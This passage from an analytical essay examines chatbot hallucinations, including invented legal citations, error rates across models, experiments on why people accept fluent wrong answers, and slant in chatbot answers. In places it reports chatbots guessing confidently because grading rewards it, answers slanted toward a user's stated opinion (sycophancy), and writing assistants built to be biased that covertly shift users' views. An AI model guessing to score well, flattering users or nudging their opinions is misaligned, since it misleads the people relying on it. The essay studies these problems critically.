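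Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a guess pays only if it has a better than 90% chance of being right. (The paper gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as two points. The formula gives three, but a reader who didn't do the division would have no reason to doubt the figure.)

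The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under this kind of grading. It doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real chatbots comes from the grading, and three of the four researchers work for OpenAI, which can choose what its own training rewards. There is good evidence that older chatbots rarely declined to answer. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an audit of five chatbots running models from 2022 to 2024. The chatbots refused only 2 of 250 health prompts, and none produced a fully accurate list of references. The auditors worded their prompts to push the chatbots towards bad advice, so ordinary questions might have produced fewer errors.

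### Citation errors in order of difficulty

Exposing a wrong citation can take anywhere from a minute to an afternoon. Suppose a court has approved how a bank managed a family trust, which ends one beneficiary's right to object to that management. The bank announced the proceeding only in a newspaper, and she never saw the notice. She asks a chatbot whether newspaper notice alone was lawful.

The leading American case is *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). The Supreme Court held that newspaper notice was not enough for beneficiaries whose addresses the bank knew, but was acceptable for those it could not find with reasonable effort.

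| Error | What the chatbot tells her | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | *Aldous v. Merchants Trust*, an invented case, forbids newspaper notice | A search for the name of the case |
| The source is real but a detail is wrong | *Mullane* dates from 1960 | A comparison of each detail with the published opinion |
| The source is real but does not say what the chatbot claims | *Mullane* requires the bank to hand every beneficiary a notice in person | A reading of the relevant passage |
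| The summary is fair but omits the decisive qualification | In *Mullane*, the Supreme Court held that a newspaper notice was not enough | A reading of the whole opinion with her own circumstances in mind |

The answer in the last row is true but incomplete. If the woman had moved abroad without telling the bank, her case might depend on the half of the ruling that the chatbot left out. Checking could make things worse, because she might find the passage in the opinion that rejects newspaper notice and become more confident in the answer. The answer about Swedish parental leave failed in the same way, by leaving out a minimum period of employment.

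Lawyers already encounter misrepresented sources in AI tools made for them. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender describes asking the AI products of Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases, questions such as whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. The answers sounded reasonable and cited real cases, but often got the content of those cases wrong.

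Automated checkers have more trouble catching a citation to the wrong page of a real case than a citation to a wrong or invented case. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from court opinions and briefs and corrupted some of them. He gave fourteen configurations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models the passage and the text of the cited source, and asked whether the source supported the claim. When he substituted an unrelated case, the models caught 93–100% of the errors. When he changed only the page number within the same case, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. A few of the altered pages may have supported the claim, since the legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84–88% of the time.

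A wrong page number is harder to catch than the table's order suggests for a wrong detail, because a checker has to read the page to discover the error, just as with a misrepresentation. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and web search, found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented rulings, but just 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. One reason is that free databases often lack the official page numbers. Wrong page numbers do less damage than misrepresented rulings, since the case still supports the argument.

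Even expert readers can miss wrong details for years. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, published a notice reminding lawyers to check their filings. The notice cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), which concerns bankruptcy appeals, apparently instead of Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which concerns lawyers' conduct. According to National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026), the error stayed on the court's website for more than two years, and a large law firm used the bankruptcy rule in its analysis of the notice. There is no evidence that AI was involved.

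Searching for a case by name or number is quick and exposes most invented cases, but a user who takes a missing entry as proof of invention will sometimes reject a genuine case. In the test by Liu and colleagues, 132 genuine citations returned no result on CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about two thirds of them as hallucinations, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter.

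Neither Verma nor Liu and colleagues tested for omitted qualifications. To do so, someone would have to decide, for each question, which qualification mattered to the user who asked it.

### What courts expose

Invented citations in court filings are the best-documented hallucinations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers opposing an airline's attempt to dismiss their client's injury claim cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, they submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which also came from ChatGPT. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fabricated opinion.

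*AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept since 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 129 entries in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted in October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

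The database does not record who noticed each error. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often point out invented cases and that judges sometimes discover them. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the opponent's lawyers found six invented cases in the opening brief, and the lawyer who had cited them responded with more. In May 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana reviewing a motion found seven quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had already caught other false quotations in a draft, and that the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it through.

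Courts expose errors that would go unnoticed elsewhere, because opposing lawyers are paid to look for them. A lawyer who shows that a cited authority does not exist weakens the other side's case and may recover the cost of the work. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a court that awarded a plaintiff's lawyer fees for dealing with the other side's citation errors. Missing the errors can mean losing those fees. In *Noland*, a California appeal, the court traced the fabrications itself, fined the lawyer responsible $10,000, and awarded the opposing side no fees (LawNext, *A new wrinkle in AI hallucination cases*, 2025). The filings and the decision then usually become public, so a researcher in Paris can count them. People who act on a chatbot's summary of an article rarely have an opponent with a reason to read the article itself.

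Even in court, plenty of citations go unchecked. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, points out that many citations support uncontroversial side points, and that checking them uses the client's money. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) recounts a California case in which a lawyer drafted an order that cited fictitious cases, and the court approved it without anyone checking the citations. The lawyer's client then appealed because the cases were fake. The appeals court agreed that this was an error, but held that the client had forfeited the complaint because his own side had written the order.

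Charlotin's count therefore leaves out many errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) adds that judges who spot a hallucination do not always mention it in a decision, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom reach the databases researchers search.

Charlotin himself does not consider the problem large. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He has also pointed out that some lawyers win despite their invented citations because they are right on the merits.

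### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers are public too, but they have no opposing party to check their references. Reviewers may read a paper closely without looking up its references, and a rival gains little by finding a false one. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports invented references in papers whose reviewers presumably knew more than most people about what language models get wrong. Some are crude, such as made-up identifiers. Others change a word or two in the title of a real paper, which a specialist could easily miss.

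The numbers are larger in medicine. PulseAugur's *AI hallucinations insert fake citations into scientific papers* summarises a study that found more than 4,000 invented references across nearly 3,000 biomedical papers, and a sharp rise in the rate since 2024. All of these references had passed whatever checks the authors and journals applied. An invented reference is the easiest citation error to expose, but somebody has to search for the paper.

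Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Nature that misspelt names, wrong years and mismatches between a paper and the work it cited were already common before chatbots existed. He regards wholly invented references as a different problem. If researchers attributed every wrong year or misdescribed finding in recent papers to AI, they would include some human errors in the count.

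### How often models invent sources

Liu and colleagues ran the clearest test of how the rate at which chatbots invent citations has changed. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT, the default models for free users from late 2023 to late 2025, and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its volume and page number. They did not check whether real cases supported the points they were cited for, so the figures are a minimum.

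Invented citations fell from around 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The researchers do not establish why, but newer models may attempt harder citations. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which appear often in legal writing, while later models cited less familiar ones and put more citations into each document. Less familiar cases would produce more errors if Kalai's argument about rarely seen facts holds. The requests resembled filings that had already got people into trouble, so the rates may not apply to other subjects.

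These rates only run to the end of 2025. The same two papers test models from 2026 only on checking other people's citations, so the figures for those models measure how often they miss errors, not how often they invent citations.

| Model | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | Citing a case that does not exist or whose name does not match | 6.57% of citations |
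| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | Accepting a wrong page number | 40% in court opinions, 18% in briefs |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Accepting a wrong page number | 44% in court opinions, 17% in briefs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Accepting a wrong page number | 64% in court opinions, 46% in briefs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with search tools | Missing a planted error of any of five types | 37% of planted errors |

A model can miss few errors just by flagging too many citations, so a low rate of missed errors doesn't always mean it is a good checker. Claude Opus 4.6 missed most of the wrong page numbers in court opinions, but it also wrongly flagged the fewest valid citations, about 4%. GPT-4o, a much older model, caught more of the errors but wrongly flagged about a third of the valid citations.

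Chatbots that search before answering should invent less because they can draw on real documents, but they can still misread them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put the hallucination rate of legal research tools with search at 17–33%. That article counted whole answers and treated real sources that did not support the claim as hallucinations, so its figures are not comparable with the 6.57%.

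### Whether convincing errors are outlasting obvious ones

A common view in 2026 is that models make fewer obvious errors but still make convincing ones. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* presents this view and describes plausible citations and mostly correct summaries as the errors that users miss, but it gives no error rates over time. According to Calvert (2026) in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements. Judges see many briefs, but the court's observation is still an impression.

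Obvious errors may be becoming less common. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but it could also occur if lawyers became more careful or judges stopped mentioning fake citations. The recent figures are also incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and Robert's article, but only 117 cases belonged to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. Late additions may shrink the drop from 462 to 376, but they probably won't erase it. Invented citations are certainly much rarer than they were with GPT-3.5, although the rise between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is evidence against a steady decline.

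Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a legal-services company, analyzed 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. The analysis covers only errors that somebody caught, so the true share of misrepresentations is probably higher. The data also cover only a single point in time, so they don't show whether convincing errors persist.

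If routine searches removed nine tenths of the invented cases in LawDistrict's sample and nothing else changed, misrepresentations and false quotations would rise from just under half of the errors to about 90%. Judges would then see mostly convincing errors, and the Fifth Circuit's observation could be accurate, even if models misrepresented cases no more often than before.

There is good evidence that convincing errors exist and are harder to catch than obvious ones. The claim that they have held steady while obvious errors declined still rests on commentary. To test it, researchers could repeat the experiment by Liu and colleagues with each new model and have lawyers read every cited case to see whether it supported the statement it was cited for. Reading 8,000 opinions closely enough to notice a missing qualification would take a team of lawyers months, much longer than looking up the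 citations.

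## Why people accept fluent wrong answers

Users who can't check a chatbot's answer can still doubt it. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar court case could treat the reply as unconfirmed, or decide that they still don't know what the court held. Several recent experiments tested how often people doubt a chatbot's answer when it is wrong, and what makes them less likely to.

### Style and length

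Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. Users rated the two equally highly, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

The two chatbots received equal ratings, but if participants preferred eloquence and none of them noticed the errors, they should have rated the eloquent chatbot higher. The tie could mean that some participants noticed errors and marked the eloquent chatbot down, while the rest preferred its style. It could also mean that neither style nor accuracy made much difference to the ratings. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would also need ratings for an eloquent chatbot that is correct and a curt one that is wrong.

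A conversational manner may make people less wary of errors they could have spotted. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports on a study by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more its users set aside what the researchers call the negative machine heuristic, the tendency to believe machines lack intuition and the human touch. This happened even when the information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Sundar points out that a conversational reply addresses the user's exact question, so it seems tailored to them. Most people should be able to recognize a ridiculous answer, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain all their trust.

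In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave participants a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its hallucinations. A polite reply may leave the reader more room to disagree. "Fluency" loosely covers several features of an answer, including politeness and chattiness, and these results suggest that they don't all have the same effect.

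One such feature is the length of the explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and co-authors (2025) varied the length of the explanations that came with a model's answers and asked participants to judge how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answer but no better at judging it. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people relied more on answers that came with an explanation, and a reader might reasonably prefer some explanation to none. Extra confidence in a longer explanation is harder to justify if the additional text doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

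### Five experiments with wrong advice

A chatbot's answer may also affect people simply by being available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 participants in total. All participants answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Such details seldom appear in online text, so language models are likely to invent them. The model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

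Participants were randomly assigned to answer with or without access to the model's advice. Anyone could decline to answer, and the main outcome was how often people did so, by writing "I don't know", leaving the box blank or typing something meaningless.

In Study 1a, with 314 people, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions and participants with AI declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, this time showing wrong answers that the model had produced earlier. The difference remained in this repeat, Study 1b, at 44% and 3%, so technical faults do not explain it.

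The researchers reused the stored wrong answers in the remaining experiments and told half the participants that accuracy would affect their pay. A correct answer earned them 10 cents, a wrong answer cost them 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. In Study 2 (812 people), participants also rated their confidence after every question. In Study 3 (843 people), the researchers dropped the ratings, in case these had encouraged guessing, and displayed the payment rule with every question. In Study 4 (853 people), the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do above search results, so participants could not avoid it by not asking.

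The table shows outcomes per 100 questions. Wrong answers are the remainder after subtracting correct answers and questions that participants declined.

| Study | Pay for accuracy | Without AI: correct / wrong / declined | With AI: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 28 / 55 / 17 | 10 / 89 / 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 33 / 46 / 21 | 17 / 81 / 2 |
| 3 | No | 28 / 40 / 32 | 11 / 87 / 2 |
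| 3 | Yes | 27 / 32 / 41 | 16 / 76 / 8 |
| 4 | No | 27 / 38 / 35 | 7 / 92 / 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 27 / 34 / 39 | 14 / 79 / 7 |

When people used the AI, they gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer "I don't know"s. Among participants who were not paid for accuracy, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% on average. The number of correct answers would have stayed the same if people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, so some people who would have answered correctly on their own gave the AI's wrong answer instead.

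Marcoccia and colleagues find this surprising because people usually give others' advice too little weight. In earlier research, people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own opinion towards an adviser's. But those people already had an opinion. Many of the participants here probably remembered the film only faintly or not at all, so they had less of an opinion to defend.

According to the paper's abstract, confidence "nearly doubled" with AI, but according to its discussion, it was roughly two and a half times as high. Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among participants not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, about two and a half times as high. Among those paid for accuracy, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5, nearly double.

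ETV Bharat's *Less Accurate, More Confident* (2026) reports a rise in confidence from 30% to 76% alongside a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, but the two results come from different experiments. Among the people whose confidence rose by that amount, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 17% to 1%.

The participants without AI declined more questions and presumably gave those questions low confidence ratings, which would pull down their average confidence. This can explain only a small part of the gap. Even if they rated every declined question at zero, their average for the questions they answered would be only about 36.

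### What paying for accuracy changed

Payment made participants with AI more accurate in all three experiments that tested it. In Study 2, their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. Paid participants also asked for advice less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. In Study 4, everyone saw the AI's advice, but payment raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so some participants must have read the AI's answer and rejected it.

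Payment had no measurable effect on the accuracy of participants without AI in Studies 3 and 4, and only a small one in Study 2. This makes sense if they were already answering as well as they could. Participants with AI had some knowledge they weren't using, and the money gave them a reason to use it. Many of the errors were therefore avoidable, at least for people who half-remembered the film.

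The researchers preregistered a prediction that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know". It did not in any of the three experiments. In Study 3, for example, payment raised the share of declined questions from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The difference between these increases, 9 and 6 percentage points, was not statistically significant, and the relative increase was larger with AI.

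Even with money at stake, most of the problem remained. Based on the averages in Study 3, a paid participant with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents without AI. Someone who answered "I don't know" to all six would lose nothing.

The bonus was only ten cents per correct answer, but the base fee was 30 pence, or roughly 40 cents, so six correct answers would have more than doubled a participant's earnings. People may put little care into a survey whatever the bonus. A larger sum or the prospect of embarrassment in front of a colleague might have closed more of the gap, but Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know. They cite earlier work in which people using automated aids made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy, which supports the view that stakes matter. Some lawyers have cited invented cases in court filings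 without checking them, despite having far more at stake than these participants, but nobody has counted the lawyers who did check.

### How an answer becomes confidence

These experiments support three explanations for why people accept wrong answers, though not equally well.

One explanation is that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. The Radboud and Penn State results fit this, but in both cases the chatbots may have differed in more than readability. A chatty answer can also be friendlier, more personal and more specific than a plain one. The politeness result also suggests that not every pleasant feature of an answer creates false confidence.

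People also accept fluent wrong answers because they take detail as a sign of knowledge, which is reasonable with human writers but not with language models. The best evidence for this explanation is the experiment by Steyvers and co-authors, who varied length directly.

The third reason is that people who have an answer available stop asking whether they know it themselves. The film experiments provide strong evidence for this, and they show that the answer need not be long or detailed. The researchers had instructed Step 3.5 Flash to answer briefly, and its short replies still nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses. A search engine might have given people a reason to pause by returning several pages that disagreed, but the AI gave them one answer. Earlier research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues found that people tend to overrate how well they can explain things after searching the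 internet, and a single decisive reply may strengthen this tendency.

They suggest that a ready answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their data fit another explanation at least as well, in which the threshold stays the same and the ready answer raises people's confidence above it. When a correct answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one costs 10 cents, answering pays on average only for someone who is more than 50% sure. In Study 2, the paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so it made sense for them to answer most questions. The paid participants without AI had an average confidence of 37.7 and still answered 79% of the questions. If anything, the group without AI answered too readily. Averages can hide variation, and people may not treat a 100-point scale as a probability. But on this reading, it was reasonable for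 the participants with AI to answer given how confident they were, even though that confidence was badly mistaken.

Reminding people that it is fine to say "I don't know" would do little for those who think they do know. An executive interviewed by ETV Bharat recommends forming a rough answer before opening the chatbot. Researchers could test this advice by having participants write down an answer and a confidence rating, then showing them the AI's answer and asking again. This would also show how often people abandon a correct answer and how confident they were in it.

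The study is also limited as evidence about doubt because the researchers counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer. They would also have counted a reply that a participant copied from the AI without believing it, perhaps because a filled-in box seemed more cooperative than a blank one. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, that participant relied on the answer while remaining skeptical of it. The confidence ratings in Study 2 suggest that most participants believed what they wrote, but the other four experiments did not collect ratings.

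### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), decision researchers at the Wharton School, call a related pattern "cognitive surrender", in which the AI in effect makes the decision and the person adopts it as their own without realizing that they have handed it over. Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does one task while the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments in which Shaw and Nave secretly controlled whether an AI's answers were accurate. Participants who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. It also persisted after the AI had made errors, perhaps because users who don't notice an error have no reason to trust the AI less.

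ETV Bharat reports that people in the Wharton research accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. The article does not specify whether this figure covers everyone who had access to the AI or only those who chose to consult it. The rate would normally be higher among those who consulted it, because people who consult a source are more likely than others to follow it.

In their film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues measured whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not do in their Wharton work. But Shaw and Nave varied the accuracy of the AI, which was almost always wrong in the film experiments.

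### Whether it was reasonable to trust the AI

The film questions were meant to elicit wrong answers from the chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the question about Monica's vehicle but often answered the others correctly. Participants using one of these models might well have scored higher than those without AI. The fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore shows what happens when the advice is wrong and the user has no warning, not how chatbots affect accuracy in general.

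People may have stopped saying "I don't know" because they were sensibly delegating to a tool they had reason to think was reliable. The researchers reject this explanation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that, and the researchers never told them which model they were using. Someone who has asked chatbots about films for a year and mostly received correct answers has decent grounds for trusting one more answer about a film. Whether trust is reasonable depends on the evidence a person has when they decide, and these participants had very little evidence against the AI.

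The design usefully separates people's behaviour from the quality of the advice, but it does not show whether they deferred blindly or had a sensible expectation that happened to fail. To find out, researchers could tell participants how often the AI is right on questions of this type, or let them learn this from feedback over many questions. If people who knew that the AI was wrong nine times out of ten still followed it, good sense would no longer be a plausible explanation.

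A chatbot's good general record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a chatbot can be right about a popular topic and wrong about an obscure one close to it, as Magnus found with his philosophical questions. A chatbot that can name a film's director and summarize the plot may have no information about the colour of a uniform. Users have good experiences mostly with popular facts, but they extend their trust to rare ones.

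A writer for ETV Bharat asked a chatbot to compare two credit cards and received a neat side-by-side comparison. For one of the cards, it listed the benefits of an unrelated third card. The writer noticed only because they had already researched the cards, and most people who ask for a comparison do so to avoid that research.

### How a more accurate chatbot can leave more errors uncaught

If people check less when they expect fewer errors, an improvement in accuracy can make each remaining error less likely to come to light. A simple model shows how. Let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the share of errors that a check exposes, *L* the time a user loses by acting on an error, and *c* the time a check takes. A user who wants to save time should check when

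*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If a check takes 2 minutes and exposes 90% of errors, and each error the user acts on wastes 20 minutes, checking saves time only when more than about 11% of answers are wrong. Checking would therefore save time with an older chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time, but not with a newer one that is wrong 5% of the time.

| | Older chatbot | Newer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 50 |
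| Average time a check saves | 3.6 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| What the user does | Checks every answer | Checks none |
| Errors caught | 180 | 0 |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 50 |
| Time lost to checks and errors | 2,400 minutes | 1,000 minutes |

The newer chatbot makes a quarter as many errors as the older one, but the user misses more than twice as many. The user is still much better off with the newer chatbot, and would be foolish to go back to the older one or to check everything. If the newer chatbot were wrong less than 2% of the time, the user would miss fewer than 20 errors, which would also be fewer than with the older chatbot.

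Earlier research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues describes how people check automated aids less as they come to trust them, though real users don't switch from checking everything to checking nothing at a precise error rate. Nobody has yet tested this tendency with Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions. They note that people might be more or less willing to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

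The model also assumes that a check works equally well on both chatbots, which may not be true, because an improvement can remove the errors that are easiest to catch first. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes Halluhard, a test by researchers from Switzerland and Germany that measures how often models cite nonexistent sources and how often a cited source fails to support the claim. On research questions, giving Claude Opus 4.5 (since replaced by newer models) access to web search cut the rate of nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%. Unsupported content fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

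Suppose that every claim with a nonexistent source also counts as unsupported, and that a user checks only whether the source exists. That user would have caught about 46% of the unsupported claims when the model had no web search. With web search, the model was much more accurate, but the user would have caught only about 24% of the unsupported claims that remained. To catch as large a share as before, the user would have to open and read the sources, which takes longer than two minutes and makes checking even less worthwhile.

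The 20 minutes is an average, so it can hide a rare error that ruins someone's savings or health. A careful user would check those answers whatever the overall error rate, if they could identify them. The calculation also leaves out losses to other people. A teacher who puts an invented finding into a lecture may lose nothing, and so has little reason to spend two minutes on a check that would mostly benefit the students.

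## Slant that cannot be seen in a single answer

Slant is a tendency to favor one side across many answers, so a single answer can be one-sided but not slanted. Checking sources can expose an unsupported claim, but it does little to expose slant, because every claim may be accurate and every source genuine.

### The forms that slant takes

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre, and thousands of residents ask a chatbot about the plan. The answers could favour the charge in several ways.

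| Form | What the answers do | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of facts | Cite cities where a charge cut traffic more often than cities where it did not | A full list of cities that have tried one |
| Omission | Rarely mention night-shift workers who have no bus home | A specialist's list of the main considerations |
| Framing | Discuss the charge as a matter of clean air and seldom as a household cost | A count of the themes in many answers |
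| Recommendation | Back the charge for most residents who ask what to think | Many residents' answers, side by side |
| Different answers to different people | Give the costs to a user who mentions being a builder, and the benefits to one who mentions being a teacher | The same question with only the occupation changed |

Recommendations are the easiest of these to count, because an answer either names a choice or does not. Framing is much harder to measure, since two people can read the same answer and disagree about what it emphasizes. Chatbots can also slant their answers towards the user's stated opinion, which is a form of sycophancy.

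### Why accurate answers can form a slanted set

Suppose there are dozens of accurate facts about the charge, half favourable and half unfavourable, and each answer has room for three. A chatbot that was equally likely to pick a fact from either side would give a quarter of its users three facts from the same side. If it were twice as likely to pick a favourable fact as an unfavourable one, two thirds of its users would still receive facts from both sides.

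So some users of the even-handed chatbot get a one-sided answer, and most users of the slanted one get an answer that covers both sides. Neither group has read anything false. A user who complains about a one-sided answer may have received it by chance, and a user who praises an answer for covering both sides may be using a slanted chatbot.

### How many answers it takes to detect a tilt

Suppose that each answer, on balance, either favours the charge or opposes it, and someone wants to know whether the chatbot splits evenly. Researchers often design such a test to raise a false alarm only 5% of the time and to detect a real tilt 80% of the time, which they call 80% power. If *p* is the share of answers that favour the charge, the number of independent answers needed is approximately

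n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

The constants 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Split between the two sides | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 80/20 | 20 |
| 70/30 | 47 |
| 60/40 | 194 |
| 55/45 | 783 |

Halving the tilt roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. A user applying the 5% standard to only ten answers would need at least nine on the same side before calling the chatbot slanted. A chatbot with a 60/40 tilt would produce that result only about one time in twenty.

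Real users are less able to detect a slant than the formula implies. Few people ask ten separate questions about a traffic charge. Follow-up questions in the same conversation are not independent, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input and it tends to stay consistent with them. The user may also misjudge which side an answer favours. But an attentive user who asks about politics every week could collect 20 answers and notice a heavy slant.

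### What the chatbot tells other people

A chatbot user does not see the answers other people get. This makes slant harder to spot than in a newspaper, which prints the same front page for all its readers, so a critic can compare it with a rival's. The difference matters most when the chatbot's answers depend on who is asking.

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, looked for such differences in several ways. When they gave language models different personas and a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, the scores differed negligibly and mostly at random. Signs of bias were stronger when a model was told about a user and then graded that user's answer. They were strongest when the researchers asked what salary a person should request and varied details such as the person's sex and origin.

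The exam result is reassuring about plain facts. Salary advice is more vulnerable to slant because there is no answer key and a range of figures would look reasonable. A woman who receives a low figure sees a sensible number and explanation. She could quickly ask again as a man, but she would need a reason to suspect that her sex had affected the answer. Even then, the two answers could differ by chance, since a model may give two figures to the same person.

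### Experiments with biased writing assistants

In several experiments, researchers deliberately biased an assistant in a known direction so they could test whether the people using it noticed the slant.

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences by themselves, so most did not just accept every suggestion.

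Only 10% of participants called the assistant unbalanced when it supported their own opinion, and 30% did when it contradicted them, although 86% of the complete sentences it suggested argued for the intended side. By the arithmetic above, a participant who had kept count would have needed only a handful of suggestions to become suspicious. People who are writing a post are not counting, so the number of answers is only part of the difficulty.

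A larger Cornell University study tested whether a warning would help. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran with 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardized tests in schools. Those who received biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. A third group read the same arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect.

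In the second experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions weeks in advance and used topics such as fracking and the death penalty. They told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the participants with an assistant described its suggestions as "reasonable and balanced".

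That phrase, which Jakesch and colleagues also used, makes the result harder to interpret. Someone can find an argument reasonable while knowing that it represents only one side, and participants had no way to report this in their answers. Fewer than three quarters may therefore have missed the bias. The failed warnings are stronger evidence, because participants who were told about the bias moved just as far as those who were not.

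One possible reason is that writing with an assistant changes what people think about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a shift from recalling ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's ideas. People who know the suggestions are biased still spend time thinking about them, and a warning does not supply the arguments they would have thought of alone. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. The experiments also measured opinions only over a short period, so the shift in opinion may fade.

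### When people noticed the bias

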